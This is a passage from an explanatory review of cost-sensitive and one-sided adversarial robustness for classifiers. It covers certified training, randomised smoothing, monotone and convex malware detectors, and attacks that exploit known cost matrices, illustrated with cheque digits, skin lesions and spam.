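This reluctance would make the network misread more real 1s, and the increase could be hard to notice in the overall error rate. Only 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s, so misreading an extra 2% of them would raise the overall error rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A bank would want the error rate for each digit before using such a network.

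With the payee's matrix, the robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947, while the share of unaltered digits misread rose from 3.39% to 3.47%. With the payer's matrix, in which only downward misreadings have a cost, the robust cost fell from 3.344 to 1.549. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Zhang and Evans tuned α for each task, while overall training does not have this setting, and because they selected the overall network for its protection against all 90 errors.

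Robust cost-sensitive training uses nearly the same formula as the ordinary version, but replaces the true digit's lead on the unaltered image with the smallest lead the adversary can leave. It reduced the robust cost to 0.915, whereas the ordinary version left it at its maximum of 85.197.

In the same test, training for overall robustness raised the average cost per unaltered digit from 0.054, for an ordinary network, to 0.252. With cost-sensitive robust training, it was 0.060. A bank that adopted overall robustness to keep out forgers would therefore make costlier mistakes on honest cheques, though most of that increase seems avoidable.

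Zhang and Evans also tested CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed much smaller alterations here, with each colour value changing by at most 2 of the 255 steps between dark and bright. The robust error for mistaking a frog for a bird fell from 19.90% to 1.20%, and for mistaking a dog for anything else from 57.20% to 28.90%. The error rate on unaltered photographs went from 31.80% to between about 25% and 32%, depending on the task. But a network that misclassifies a quarter of unaltered photographs is not much use. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that the method works only for toy models and simple kinds of alteration. The computation needed for the bounds can grow with the square of the network's size, and for CIFAR-10 they had to use an approximation during training.

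### Certificates from random noise

Xin and colleagues avoid this limit with randomised smoothing, a method that treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to every pixel in each of many copies of an image. The network classifies each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed, and the designer chooses its standard deviation, σ.

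An adversary who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies in each class cannot change greatly. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. An alteration of straight-line length d can lower a class with share p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, and can raise a rival with share q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ) at most. The two shares meet when

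d = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

This distance is the certified radius. No shorter alteration can put the rival ahead.

The standard radius is calculated by comparing the correct answer with the most common wrong answer, whatever that error costs. Xin and colleagues define two radii that count only the costly wrong answers. The groupwise radius uses the most common of these, while the pairwise radius uses one at a time, which is useful when their costs differ.

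In this invented example, σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 80% of the noisy copies of a 4 as a 4, 15% as a 1, 2% as a 9, 0.5% as a 5 and the rest as a 0, 2 or 3. Only mistaking a digit for a higher one has a cost.

| Radius | Rival | Share of copies | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 15% | 0.47 |
| Groupwise | 9 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Pairwise, for 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.85 |

If the budget is 0.5, the standard radius is too short to certify the image, but the groupwise radius certifies it against every upward misreading. The network is the same in both cases, and the groupwise radius is longer only because it covers fewer kinds of error.

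The advantage of the groupwise radius over the standard one depends on the cost matrix. The two are equal if every wrong answer is costly, or if the most common wrong answer is. The second case could happen often with handwriting, because a 4 probably looks more like a 9 than like a 1.

### How many copies are enough?

Computing the exact shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so the method estimates them by sampling. It uses a small first sample to identify the most common answer and a larger one to count how often each answer occurs. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of error, which Xin and colleagues call α. This α is unrelated to the one in the training formula above.

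The usual method computes only a lower confidence bound on the share of the most common answer, then assumes that all the remaining copies belong to a single rival. For the 4 in the example, even if the 80% were known exactly, the method would assign the other 20% to one rival, and the radius would shrink from 0.47 to 0.42.

Xin and colleagues also compute an upper confidence bound for each costly target and use the largest. They allow a probability of α/2 for an error in the first bound and divide the other α/2 equally among the costly targets, so the probability that any bound is wrong is at most α. When there are more costly targets, each gets a smaller share, which makes its bound looser. On photographs of cats, with a network trained only on noisy images, the usual estimate gave the longer radius for 0.9% of images when one target was costly and for 22.1% when all nine were.

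The algorithm therefore returns the larger of the two radii. The published proof covers each radius separately, and the same reasoning applied to the larger of the two allows an error probability of up to 1.5α. The difference hardly matters when α is tiny, but a bank that quoted the guarantee to a regulator should use 1.5α.

### Training for a longer radius

These certificates work with any network, but some networks produce much larger radii than others. The radius is unsuitable for training because it depends on counts of the network's answers, which usually stay the same when the weights change slightly. Xin and colleagues replace the counts with the average probability the network gives each class, which changes smoothly with the weights.

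They then add a margin loss for the radius r:

loss = γ − r if r is between 0 and γ, and 0 otherwise.

The margin loss applies only to images that the classifier gets right but whose radius does not exceed γ. Misclassified images are left to the ordinary part of the training. For images from a sensitive class, the margin loss uses the pairwise radius for each costly target and is multiplied by the cost. Xin and colleagues set γ at 16 for sensitive classes and 4 for the others, so the loss still applies to sensitive images at radii where it no longer applies to other images.

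They compared this with a simpler remedy, reweighting, which counts sensitive images more heavily in existing training methods. The table gives the share of sensitive CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labels correctly and that are certified against the costly errors, with σ and the budget both set to 0.5.

| Costly errors | Best method that ignores costs | Best reweighted method | Margin loss |
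|---|---|---|---|
| Cat taken for anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer taken for anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Cat taken for dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat taken for bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

The margin loss did best in every row, and accuracy over all ten classes stayed at about 67%. But reweighting accounts for most of the improvement. For cats misclassified as any other class, the margin loss improved on reweighting by only 1.3 percentage points. Xin and colleagues also found that a weight of just 1.1 on the sensitive images nearly always worked best, so a designer with little time could get much of the benefit by changing only that weight. The margin loss is most clearly worth the extra effort when there is a single costly target, such as a dog.

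Increasing protection still reduces accuracy. When Xin and colleagues raised the weight of the margin loss from 1 to 6, certified robustness rose from 22% to 81% and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which gave 51% robustness and 67% accuracy.

They also compared their smoothing method with Zhang and Evans's convex bound on CIFAR-10, with σ and the budget both at 0.25. Against mistaking a cat for a dog, smoothing certified 93.5% of images and the convex bound 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with smoothing and 61.2% with the convex bound. When the costs of mistaking a cat for a bird, a deer and a dog were set at 1, 1 and 10, the robust cost was 2.39 with smoothing and 2.78 with the convex bound. Smoothing's main advantage was therefore its accuracy in the single-pair case, and it lowered the robust cost only modestly when one error cost far more than the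 others.

The convex bound gives a proof, while smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and requires the classifier to process many noisy copies of every image. But smoothing works on large networks and on images too large for the convex method, such as those in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Xin and colleagues applied smoothing to ImageNet and report gains of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points for classes such as street signs and traffic lights.

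### A test on skin lesions

Their most realistic test uses HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The classifier labels each lesion as malignant or benign, and missing a malignant lesion costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The margin loss achieved a certified robustness of 34.4%, compared with 21.1% for the best method that ignores costs and 21.7% for the best reweighted method. These percentages appear to refer only to malignant lesions, since none exceeds the share of malignant lesions that the same method classifies correctly.

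That share, known as recall, was 41.3% for the margin loss and 25.0% for the best method that ignores costs. So even when nobody alters the photographs, the most successful classifier misses more than half of the malignant lesions. An ordinary network without smoothing had almost the same recall, 39.3%. Xin and colleagues stress that its precision was far worse, since only 3.4% of the lesions it called malignant really were, compared with 52.0% for the margin loss. But that network is a weak standard for comparison, because one malignant type makes up about 5% of the photographs, so even random guessing would be more precise.

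With two classes, each lesion has only one possible wrong answer. The groupwise and standard radii are therefore the same, and the narrower certificate brings no benefit. The improvement on skin lesions comes from the training alone.

### Training without a certificate

Adversarial training is a common way to harden a network against attacks, but it gives no proof of robustness. The designer runs known attacks on the training images, adds the altered images to the training data, and trains the network to classify them correctly. This process can also take into account the costs of different errors.

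In *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2018) add a penalty for each wrong class that grows as the network's probability for that class rises relative to its probability for the true class. A matrix sets the weight of each penalty. Their algorithm starts with the most costly error and raises its weight until accuracy on unaltered images falls below a set level, then moves on to the next. The weight needed to prevent an error is therefore separate from the error's cost, whereas the formula of Zhang and Evans uses the same number for both.

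In a test on German road signs, Luo and colleagues assigned most of the cost to mistaking a stop sign for something else. Their network correctly classified 77% to 85% of the altered stop signs, depending on which of three attacks they used, compared with 56% to 64% for the best of three other defences. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by at most one percentage point. They had trained the network on altered images from one of these attacks, and the results don't show how it would perform against an attack designed for it.

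In *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) start from banknotes, where an adversary would rather attack the large denominations. They protect one chosen class by making any error into or out of it ten times as costly as other errors. This only partly fits the banknote problem, because a criminal gains if a machine takes his $1 note for $100 but not if it takes his $100 note for $1.

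On CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes classified correctly under one common attack rose from 22% to 55% when aeroplanes were the protected class. But the 22% came from a network with no adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the costs. Under another attack, devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, every network in the experiment scored 0% on every protected class. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method made little difference against any attack. A certificate would have shown in advance that the network had no guaranteed protection.

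### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate against costly errors does not prevent an adversary from causing other errors. In the smoothing example, an alteration of length 0.5 could lower the share of copies read as a 4 to 44% and raise the share read as a 1 to 49%, so the classifier would read a 1. The share read as a 9 could not exceed 15%, so a forger would gain nothing, but a vandal who wanted an honest payee to be underpaid might succeed. If the bank cares about such errors, it has to give them a cost, which removes some of the advantage of a sparse cost matrix.

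Under Zhang and Evans's definition, a 4 can count as protected even if the network reads it as a 1 before anyone alters it, because only the bounds for the higher digits matter. Xin and colleagues exclude such cases by setting the radius to zero whenever the smoothed classifier is wrong.

The experiments also certify one digit at a time. If the software finds and separates the digits correctly, certifying every digit against upward misreadings rules out misreading the whole amount as a larger one. But if 95% of digits have a certificate and failures are independent, only about 86% of three-digit amounts have a certificate for every digit.

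The budget is a greater problem for cheques. Balkanski and colleagues attacked commercial software by flipping about a dozen pixels in the courtesy amount. Each flip changes a pixel by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the budget of 0.2 in the MNIST experiments. Twelve flips move the image a straight-line distance of √12, or about 3.5, seven times the usual budget of 0.5 in the smoothing experiments. With noise of σ = 0.5, Xin and colleagues found notable gains only up to a budget of about 1.5, and they suggest that the certificates can't handle larger budgets. More noise would allow larger radii but make the digits harder to read.

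A budget of 0.2 per pixel is also too small to add much protection if a bank's software first converts the cheque to black and white, because that step already undoes most changes of this size on a clean scan. A useful certificate for such a bank would have to limit how many pixels the forger can flip, but both methods limit how much the pixel values can change.

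## What if only one direction of error pays?

Malware authors and spammers benefit when software accepts a malicious input as harmless, but not when it rejects a harmless one. Their attacks fit a one-sided threat model, in which the adversary tries to cause only misses (false negatives). False alarms (false positives) still harm the defender, but no adversary is trying to cause them.

The defender therefore needs guarantees only for malicious inputs. As with the skin lesions, this doesn't make an existing two-class model easier to certify, but it does widen the choice of models. The defender can use a model that is hard to trick into accepting malicious inputs, even if it is easy to trick into rejecting benign ones.

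### Scores that additions cannot lower

Just as a spammer can add ordinary words to an email, a malware author can add data that his program never uses. A monotone classifier makes such additions useless. Describe each input by a list of features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and write x ≤ x′ if x′ has every feature that x has. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier flags x as malicious and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier is monotone if

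x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the classifier flags a program, it also flags every version of that program with extra features. This is true no matter how much the attacker adds or how well he knows the classifier. Unlike the adjusted filter in the 2004 spam game, the classifier doesn't depend on predicting what the attacker will do.

Suppose a detector checks whether a program deletes backups, encrypts many files, and contains text from a popular game. Ordinary training gives these features weights of 2, 3 and −4. The last weight is negative because the game text is more common in harmless programs. The detector flags any program with a total of at least 2. A monotone version can't use negative weights, so its third weight is zero.

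| Program | Deletes backups | Encrypts files | Game text | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The same ransomware with game text added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A real game that deletes its old backups | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| A malicious program that only deletes backups | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The monotone detector catches the disguised ransomware that the ordinary one misses. But it gives the last two programs the same score, so it has to flag both or neither. Any monotone classifier, however complicated, that flags the malicious program must also flag the game, because the game has every feature of the malicious program plus one more.

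### Which features can an attacker only add?

The guarantee is useful only if real attackers find it hard to remove features. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined 13 categories of features that earlier researchers had used to detect Windows malware. For each category, they asked which changes an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. They kept eight categories, some only after changing how they recorded the features.

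| Feature | What an attacker can easily do | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions the program uses | Add functions it doesn't need | Kept them |
| Number of files opened | Open more | Recorded it as yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32" |
| Packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) | Start using one, or switch to another | Recorded only whether the program uses any packer |
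| Signature of a trusted company | Remove it, but not obtain one | Recorded a 1 if the signature is missing |
| Network addresses contacted | Change them freely | Dropped them |

A monotone classifier can still use evidence that a program is harmless, such as a signature, provided the attacker can't fake that evidence. The classifier treats a missing signature as suspicious, so adding one would lower the score, but the researchers assume an attacker can't do this.

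The researchers tested the method on more than 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on submitted files. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products had flagged it. They chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier using all the features caught 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

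Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the monotone rule and a smaller feature set, because the monotone classifier had only about half as many features. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each. Both classifiers also need regular retraining. The monotone classifier trained on scans from before March 2013 caught 57% of the malware at that date with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but by June 2014 it caught only 44% with a rate of 4.6%.

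An operator can recover most of the lost detection by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one flags it. One such pair caught 73% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% by itself, and an attacker can't get those programs past it by making only the easy changes. The other 17% depend on the ordinary classifier, which an attacker can still fool. If nobody tries to evade detection, the pair does almost as well as the ordinary classifier alone.

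Microsoft uses monotone models in much the same way. It credits Berkeley research by Incer and colleagues as the inspiration, and deployed its first such models in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus product in late 2018. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it runs both and combines the results. The company says that one monotone model alone blocks malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The figure is evidence that the idea works outside the laboratory, but it comes from the seller and without a false-alarm rate.

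### Networks without negative weights

A neural network can be monotone too. If all its weights are zero or positive, raising an input can't lower the total at any unit, and so can't lower the final score. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) kept weights from being negative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of harmless inputs still influence training, because they help to set the threshold a score must reach, but adding them to an input can't lower its score.

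The researchers trained two malware detectors on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000. The first, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The second looks for particular six-byte fragments. The researchers also built spam filters from two public email collections, one from 2006 and one from 2007. The simulated attacker knew everything about each model but could only add content.

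| Detector | Attacks that succeed, ordinary | Attacks that succeed, non-negative | Accuracy without attack, ordinary | Accuracy without attack, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Six-byte fragments | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models were very easy to fool. Seven added words got every spam email past the 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter. The zeros for the non-negative models follow from their design, so the loss of accuracy and the 0.6% of attacks that succeeded against MalConv are more informative.

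In theory, that figure should also have been zero. MalConv keeps the strongest response to each pattern anywhere in the file, and extra bytes can't lower a maximum. But it also pads short files to a fixed length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malice. Adding bytes to a short file, even random ones, replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the network ignore padding. The guarantee applies to features, and an attacker can remove a feature just by adding bytes to a file.

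The method works much less well with more than two classes. When Fleshman and colleagues tried it on digits and photographs, it gave some protection against weaker attacks that aimed for a confident wrong answer, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat it. A cheque reader therefore can't simply adopt non-negative weights.

### A certificate from a convex score

Monotone models resist unlimited additions but offer no protection against removals. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) instead consider an attacker who can make any kind of change, up to a limited size. Their classifier computes a score g(x) and flags x as malicious if the score is above zero. They build the network so that g is convex, which means its graph curves upwards like a bowl, or is flat, and never lies below any of its tangents.

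Let ∇g(x) be the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input value. If an attacker changes x by δ, convexity guarantees that

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ.

The right-hand side is the height of the tangent at the new point. A change of length ‖δ‖ can lower it by at most ‖∇g(x)‖ × ‖δ‖, which happens when the attacker moves straight down the slope. The new score is therefore certain to stay above zero if

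‖δ‖ < g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

The fraction on the right is the certified radius. It is long when the score is high and the slope is gentle.

For example, suppose an input is two numbers, a and b, with the score a² + b² − 1. The harmless inputs then form a disc of radius 1 around the origin. At the point (2, 0), the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the certified radius is 0.75. The true distance to the disc is 1, so the certificate is correct but somewhat conservative. A tangent gives a lower limit on a convex score but no upper limit, so the argument can show that a malicious input stays malicious but not that a harmless one stays harmless.

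A convex network needs non-negative weights only after the first layer. First-layer weights can be negative, so adding a feature can still lower the score. But if the network classifies two inputs as harmless, it must also classify every blend of them as harmless. Pfrommer and colleagues relax this restriction for difficult images by first computing extra features, such as how far each pixel is from its average value. They must then divide the radius by the largest factor by which this step can stretch a change to the input.

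They tested the method on four two-class problems: the digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs, and families of malware. They measured the radius in three ways. When the budget limits the sum of the changes to all pixels, their radii matched or beat those of every other method they tried, and on the malware files their radii were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing. When the budget limits straight-line distance, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with normally distributed noise. When the budget limits the change to each pixel separately, a specialised type of network did clearly better than their method on the digits and the shirts.

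The certificates are also fast to compute, since they need only the score and its gradient. Certifying a malware file took about 0.003 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for randomised smoothing.

The malware test contained no harmless programs, which makes it less realistic. Licences generally prevent researchers from sharing such programs, so the network had to distinguish one malware family from a mixture of 24 others. Each pixel represented one byte, so a certified radius of r covers any change to up to about r bytes. But reordering a few unrelated instructions can change many bytes without affecting what the program does. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the certificate as mainly illustrative.

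Limiting the sum of the changes would suit black-and-white cheques better, since flipping one pixel adds exactly 1 to the sum. A radius above 12 would cover a dozen flipped pixels, about as many as the high-confidence attacks on commercial software had to flip in the courtesy amount. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, though they did not test cheques. Pairs such as 4 and 9 or 7 and 9 were among the hardest to certify. They also outline a way to protect one class among many, but a cheque reader would need more than that, because every digit except 9 can be misread as a higher one.

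It is also unclear how well convex networks can handle difficult images. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some convex network classifies every cat and dog image in their training data correctly. Without the extra features, however, the network they trained got only 73.4% of those images right, and 57.3% of new ones.

Convexity can rule out misses if the true boundary is known. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) applies it to power grids, where equations define which operating conditions are safe. The method rescales the network's safe region until it lies entirely inside the true one. No equations define harmless software, so a malware certificate can only cover programs that the detector already flags.

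### What if the attacker removes or rewrites features?

A spammer can rephrase his message instead of adding to it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives the example of a spammer who might defeat a filter by deleting a word as common as "just". With a monotone filter, deleting a word helps only if that word counts toward spam, but the message may contain many such words that the spammer doesn't need. Malware authors can use a packer to hide most of a program's contents at once.

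Both Incer et al. and Fleshman et al. reply that they never intended to stop every attack. They want to rule out the easiest attacks and force the attacker to try something harder. This is a reasonable aim, because an attacker who has to rewrite his program for every release may no longer make a profit. But neither paper measures how much the harder attack would cost him.

Another defence is to run the program in a closed environment and judge it by its actions, since a packed program still has to act. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies a monotone model to the log of those actions. Each new line can never lower the estimated probability of malware, so harmless activity can't hide malicious activity. A program that detects the closed environment can still keep malicious actions out of the log by delaying them until it runs elsewhere.

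*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies randomised smoothing, which covers removals as well as additions, to a program's features. This protects harmless verdicts as well as malicious ones, so it does not use the one-sided threat model. *More Is Never Less* (2026) points out that smoothing on a program's raw bytes covers only edits up to a limited size. The paper returns to additions and combines a monotone final stage with a method that treats a program as a collection of parts. It tests the detector month by month as the operator retrains it, which is closer to real use than a single test.

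### What if a feature is not really monotone?

Choosing the features requires judgement, and a wrong judgement breaks the guarantee. Incer and colleagues assume that an attacker can't get a trusted company's signature on malware. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain valid signing certificates, and its examples of signed malware include the ransomware LockerGoga. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues accept only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. A stolen key from one of these companies would still help an attacker, though a certificate in the name of an obscure business would not.

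*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that attackers can modify almost every feature at least partly, so a detector can't rely on unchangeable features alone. It proposes learning both a transformation of the features into ones an attacker can only increase and a monotone classifier that uses them. It also proves that every detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. For example, the detector's own output can serve as the only feature. If no permitted change can turn "malicious" into "harmless", the attacker can't lower that feature. The monotone form therefore excludes no robust detector, but the theorem doesn't make good features easier to find.

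### How many false alarms will an operator accept?

A detector that flags every file can't be evaded, so a guarantee against misses means little without the false-alarm rate. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that harmless traffic vastly outnumbers malicious traffic and that blocking it is extremely expensive. Suppose a company scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious. At the average rates Incer and colleagues report, their monotone detector would catch 619 malicious files and raise 9,990 false alarms, or about 16 for each malicious file caught. The ordinary detector would raise about 12 for each one it caught.

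Fleshman and colleagues argue that non-negative weights suit security products, where more misses are usually acceptable to avoid false alarms. In their malware tests, the loss of accuracy came mostly from extra misses. But in the spam tests, if the test emails had the same mix of spam and genuine mail as the full collections, the published figures imply that the share of genuine mail the filter blocked rose from about 5% to 15% in 2006, and from 0.2% to 7% in 2007. A higher threshold would reduce these rates, but the filter would then miss more spam.

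The certificates for convex networks have a similar gap. To compare methods fairly, Pfrommer and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier was equally accurate on both classes. An antivirus company would choose a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which would lower every score and shorten the certified radii.

The problem remains with two detectors, because their false alarms add up unless they flag the same harmless files. To keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%, Incer and colleagues had to make each detector flag fewer files than it would alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.56% but only 37% at 0.24%, so the protection against evasion covered fewer malicious programs.

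## What goes wrong when the costs are mistaken or known to the attacker?

A cost-sensitive defence accepts more low-cost errors to reduce the number of high-cost ones. A defender who has the costs wrong will tolerate the wrong errors, and an attacker who knows the costs can look for weaknesses among the errors the defender tolerates. When researchers attacked classifiers whose costs they knew, they raised the average cost of the errors, though it stayed well below that of an ordinary classifier. The main studies of cost-sensitive robustness don't test an attacker who switches from a protected error to an unprotected one. Such a switch could leave the defender worse off than before, and research on how robustness varies between classes gives some idea of when this might happen.

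### Attacking a classifier whose costs are known

Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, started with three image classifiers that others had hardened by adversarial training. These classifiers labelled 62% to 68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers kept the networks unchanged and added a final step that picks the class with the lowest expected cost. In their cost matrix, missing a sensitive class costs 200 and a false alarm costs 5.

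The simulated attacker knew the matrix, could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 steps, and used three kinds of attack. The first pushed each photograph towards a random wrong class, and the second towards a wrong class with an especially high cost. The third, called maxi-min, had no target class. The classifier always picks the answer with the lowest expected cost, so this attack altered the photograph to make that lowest expected cost as high as possible.

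In theory, maxi-min is the weaker approach. In the researchers' own three-class example, it can raise the expected cost to 2.4 at most, while a successful push towards the right class would cost the defender 10. But such pushes often fail against a hardened network. These are the results for 50,000 photographs and the network the attacker had used to prepare them:

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary rule | Average cost, ordinary rule | Accuracy, cost-sensitive rule | Average cost, cost-sensitive rule |
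|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The cost-sensitive rule had a lower average cost under the worst of these attacks than the ordinary rule had with no attack. But the random-target attack lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the ordinary rule. The average cost per error under that attack was about 5, so at most about 2% of the errors can have been misses at a cost of 200, and nearly all the errors had a low cost in the matrix.

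The attacker doesn't need the defender's own network. When Hartnett and colleagues submitted the same maxi-min photographs to the other two networks, the average cost under the cost-sensitive rule rose from 2.68 to 3.66 on one and from 2.91 to 3.99 on the other. But the attacker had the correct cost matrix in every test, and they leave open whether an attacker could work it out by watching the classifier's answers.

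They also tested calibration, which adjusts a network's scores so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Here it made the network slightly less confident. On unaltered photographs, the average cost hardly changed, but accuracy under the cost-sensitive rule fell from 61.2% to 57.5%. A likely reason is that a less confident network assigns more probability to the sensitive classes, and the rule predicts those classes even when their probability is very low. Calibration lowered the average cost from 4.16 to 3.39 against a maxi-min attacker who had calibrated his own copy of the network. Against random targets, it raised the cost from 2.94 to 3.21.

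Hartnett and colleagues treat the attacker's choice among six attacks and the defender's choice among four prediction rules as a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, both sides calibrate, the attacker uses maxi-min, the defender uses the cost-sensitive rule, and the average cost is 3.39. This result may not hold against an attacker who takes more than the ten steps used in the game to adjust each photograph. With 100 or 200 steps, many of the attacks did considerably more damage, and against the cost-sensitive rule, maxi-min became less effective relative to the others.

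### Why false alarms become easier to force

Hartnett and colleagues observe that if the cost of a miss grew without limit, the classifier would always predict the sensitive class. With two classes, the classifier raises an alarm when the estimated probability of the sensitive class exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. This threshold falls as the cost of a miss rises, so an attacker who wants a false alarm has to raise the probability less.

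Suppose a network gives a harmless lesion a 0.1% probability of being malignant and a malignant lesion a 99.9% probability. The table shows how far an attacker would have to shift the odds of malignancy to change each answer.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold for an alarm | To force a false alarm, multiply the odds by | To force a miss, divide the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
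| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | No change needed | 1,000,000 |

At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the attacker must raise the harmless lesion's predicted probability of malignancy to about 9%. At 100 to 1, about 1% is enough, and at 1,000 to 1 the classifier labels the lesion malignant even if the image is unaltered. With the costs in the RAND experiment, the threshold between one sensitive class and one ordinary class is 5/205, or about 2.4%.

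The arithmetic gives the required shift in the odds, but how much the image must change to produce that shift depends on the network. Hartnett and colleagues published only accuracy and average cost, so readers can't tell how many of the errors were false alarms.

A dishonest clinic or a saboteur would benefit from forcing false alarms. The matrix sets the cost of a miss at 100 times that of a false alarm, so by its figures a saboteur needs 100 false alarms to do as much damage as one miss. That could understate the harm, because the doctors who check the alarms have limited time and will reach the real tumours late if there are enough false ones. The cost of one false alarm then depends on how many others there are, which a fixed matrix can't represent.

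### When the attacker changes his target

Xin and colleagues assume that attackers have little incentive to cause an error that has zero cost in the matrix. This may be true only while a more profitable error is available. Once the defender blocks that error, the attacker may switch to a zero-cost one, an effect called displacement.

In an invented example, a bank finds that forgers have been getting its software to read 4s as 9s, and retrains the software to prevent that one error. A forger submits 100 altered $401 cheques a month, and the bank loses whatever he gains.

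| Misreading | Loss each time | Success rate before retraining | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 taken for 9 | $500 | 20% | 2% |
| 4 taken for 7 | $300 | 10% | 40% |

Before the retraining, the forger aims for a 9 and takes $10,000 a month, because a 7 would bring him only $3,000. The bank's loss falls to $1,000 if he keeps aiming for a 9 afterwards, but rises to $12,000, more than before the retraining, if he switches to a 7. A test that counted only the protected error would show a 90% improvement in both cases.

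The loss rises in this example because the retraining made the other error easier. If the success rate for a 7 had stayed at 10%, the forger could have switched and still taken only $3,000. In general, if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and the free errors get no easier, the attacker's switch to another error can't leave the defender worse off than before the retraining. The attacker had already chosen the error that paid best, so the remaining errors can't pay him more.

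Displacement can also raise the bank's loss when that loss differs from the forger's gain. Suppose one error earns a forger $300 and costs the bank $300, while another would earn the forger $100 but cost the bank $600 because it makes an honest customer's payments bounce. If the bank blocks only the first error and the forger switches to the second, the forger's income falls by two thirds and the bank's loss doubles.

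The robustness scores in Zhang and Evans and in Xin and colleagues count only errors that carry a cost, so they would not change if errors without a cost became easier to force. Zhang and Evans plot how often their proof fails for each of the 90 pairs of digits under the payee's and the payer's matrices, but they comment only on the pairs that carry a cost. Neither paper simulates an attacker who chooses a new target after seeing the defence.

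### Does protecting one class weaken the others?

The best evidence on this comes from research on fairness between classes, which began with the discovery that adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photographs of each class. Without adversarial training, their attack fooled the network on every image of every class. The table shows how adversarial training changed this.

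| Class | Unaltered images misread, ordinary training | Unaltered images misread, adversarial training | Images misread under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

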